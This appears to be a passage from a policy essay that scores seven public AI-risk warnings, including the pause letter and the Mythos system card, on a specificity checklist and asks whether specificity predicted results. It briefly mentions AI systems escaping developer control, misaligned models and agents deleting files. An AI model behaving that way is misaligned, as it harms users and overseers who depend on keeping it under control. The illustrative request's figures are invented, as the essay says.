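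| Bores and colleagues: state legislators' statement, September 2026 | Hazard: "models from going rogue", "essential systems". Action: "establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" | Time and evidence: "recent reports". Addressee: "all frontier AI laboratories". Deadline: "immediately" | Likelihood, reply | 4 | Attention |
| Future of Life Institute: pause letter, 2023 | Hazard: "flood our information channels with propaganda". Action: "pause". Deadline: "at least 6 months". Evidence: "extensive research", with footnotes | Time: "now becoming human-competitive". Addressee: "all AI labs" | Likelihood, reply | 5 | A place on the agenda |
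| Anthropic: Mythos Preview system card, April 2026 | Hazard: "accelerate offensive exploitation". Addressee: "we". Action: "release the model to a small number of partners". Evidence: scores on named tests | Time: "is able to". Trigger: safeguards planned for later "general-release models" | Likelihood, reply | 5 | A changed decision, by Anthropic itself |

None of the seven warnings includes a request for a reply. This is the easiest omission to fix, because a request takes one sentence and doesn't commit the signatories to any particular view of AI.

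None of the seven warnings includes a number for likelihood either. In the Mythos card, Anthropic calls the catastrophic risks from biological weapons and from misaligned models "low" or "very low". It gives no such rating for hacking, although hacking was its main reason for restricting the model.

Some scores depend on how much of the page counts. Above the Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute explains that AI companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade" and lists possible harms, including extinction. If that introduction counted, the statement would score three points instead of two, but it still wouldn't specify who should impose the ban. The headline of Nolan (2025), *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, addressed the call to "AI labs", though governments normally impose prohibitions.

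The July statement by AI employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, loses a point in a similar way, because its organisers left checkable evidence in the comments instead of including it in the statement. In one comment, Dawn Song of Meta cites two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Anthropic's Mythos card reports that the new model reproduced 83% of 1,507 known flaws on CyberGym, compared with 67% for the company's previous best.

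A "yes" can also be generous. The pause letter gets its point for evidence from a footnote citing 12 books and papers on the dangers of AI, but a reader could accept all 12 and still doubt that GPT-4 was the right place to stop. The state legislators get theirs for action because anyone could tell whether the companies had agreed on a framework, but the companies could satisfy the request with a very weak one.

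### How the results compare

The extinction statement reached the agenda because several leaders quoted it. The pause letter also did, as a dozen members of the European Parliament responded within a month by calling for a summit on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", but the institute organised the letter, and no laboratory paused. *Pacing the Frontier* reached the agenda because state legislators took up its central phrase, although the signatories had addressed Washington.

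For the other three, the evidence shows only that they attracted attention. "We Must Act Now" had nearly 2,000 signatures within days, from people as far apart as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. Axios attributes this breadth to the organisers' keeping the text "tight and vague". But the vagueness also led John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, to object that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He would have had less to object to if the text had made a specific proposal, such as improving job statistics.

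The Statement on Superintelligence has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. Its wording was still in use in 2026, when the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduced principles from the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One of those principles repeats the statement's ban and both conditions for lifting it almost word for word. But the Future of Life Institute helped to organise both the statement and the declaration, so the repetition doesn't show that anyone new was persuaded.

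As for the legislators' framework, no such agreement existed in early December. The companies were still proposing limits to one another.

### A request that meets all eight items

*Pacing the Frontier* ends with a 27-word request. This illustrative version uses invented figures, and its dates are chosen as if the signatories had published it in July 2026.

> We estimate a 10% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI systems that do their own research will improve too fast for their developers to control and will shut down hospitals, banks and power grids. The attached audit gives the share of research that AI already does at each of our companies. We ask the Secretary of Commerce to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with British and Japanese testers on a way to check how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, and to publish the method by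 March 31, 2027. If an auditor finds before then that AI has doubled the speed of research at any of our companies, please publish within 30 days whatever is ready. Please tell us in writing by September 30, 2026, whether you will do this and, if not, why. We will publish your answer, or report on October 1 that we did not receive one.

The new version gets full marks because it was written to fit the checklist, so it is more useful to compare what the Secretary could do with each version. The original doesn't specify whether the job belongs to the Commerce Department. The Secretary could immediately forward the new version to the standards institute, or refuse it and have to explain why. The request is still only for a tool, so granting it wouldn't slow any company down.

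The longer text would have drawn fewer signatures, and the comments beneath the original suggest who might not have signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote of a "deadly race", might decline because he finds the 10% figure far too low, while a colleague who considers the danger remote might decline because it is too high. The organisers could avoid this by letting each signatory enter an estimate and publishing the range.

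Stephanie Chan of Google might not support the date, since the speed of progress has surprised her "again and again" even though she constantly revises her predictions. People with other main concerns might not support the sentence about hospitals and power grids. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand "societal-scale changes", which sounds more like worry about how people will live with AI than about machines attacking the grid.

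Specifying what to measure would be riskier, because it could divide the most senior signatories. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic both signed in July, but by December they were publicly disagreeing about whether perplexity was a good basis for limits. If the July text had called for a perplexity limit, Kaplan would probably have refused to sign. A limit based on computing power might have made someone else refuse.

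The trigger could put off signatories who oppose stopping, because they may see a rule that speeds up the work when AI accelerates as the first step towards a pause. The audit would be hardest for ordinary employees to supply, because they signed as individuals and most could not release their employers' figures without permission. Amodei and the chief scientists were better placed to get that permission. If they had agreed to supply the audit, the other signatories could have referred to it.

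Naming the Secretary and demanding a reply would be easy in principle, because people can do both whatever they believe about AI. But company leaders need the administration's goodwill, and some might not want to publicize a cabinet member's failure to reply. A nonprofit could send the request and track the reply for them.

The losses might also be smaller than the comments suggest, because people sign texts they only partly agree with. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wrote that not all signatories of the pause letter agreed "a hundred percent" and that this was fine.

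### Why the scores don't explain the results

The scores give little evidence that specific warnings work better. The system card has the best result and shares the top score with the pause letter, but no company did what the letter asked. Without the card, higher scores don't go with better results. The three documents that reached an agenda average 2.7 points, and the three that only attracted attention average 3. Even if scores had nothing to do with results, the most successful document would have a two-in-seven chance of being one of the top two scorers.

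The card also scored high partly because it was written after the decision. Anthropic controlled the model and had already decided to restrict it, so it could easily name the actor and the action. Anthropic changed its mind because of an earlier warning, the internal test result, which outsiders can't score. People who can already act will generally write more specifically than people who must first persuade someone else, whatever effect the wording has.

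The documents also had different purposes. The Center for AI Safety wanted the extinction statement to open up discussion and create common knowledge. Neither goal required an addressee or a deadline, so the statement's score of half a point out of eight doesn't mean it failed.

Scoring only the text of a warning also misses how it reaches people. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety joined a campaign led by online video creators whose statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but names no addressee. According to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the centre will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, and the campaign collects postal codes so that each signature can go to the signer's own representative. The checklist would still give the campaign no points for an addressee.

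Other events make it hard to credit any one text with prompting Amodei's plan. In the nine days between the state legislators' statement and the plan, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and Senator Hawley opened his investigation. In the same period, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Amodei may have been responding to one of these events, to the summer's hacking incidents, or to none of them, since he could easily have started drafting such a long essay before September.

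Another problem is that all seven warnings are famous, so the list can't show whether vague or specific warnings are more likely to go unnoticed. The newest also had only three months to produce a result, while the pause letter had more than three and a half years.

The scores would be more trustworthy if several people produced them independently. AHRQ advises raters to score the same two leaflets separately, discuss where they differ, and repeat this until they agree on most items. Weighting the items equally is also questionable, because a warning with no addressee could score seven out of eight and still leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

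An experiment would better test whether specific wording matters. A campaign group could write to 200 mayors about AI agents that delete files on city computers. Half the mayors, chosen at random, would get a vague letter, and the rest would get one with a named setting to change, a date and a request for a reply. If five cities changed the setting after the vague letter and 15 after the specific one, the difference would probably not be due to chance.
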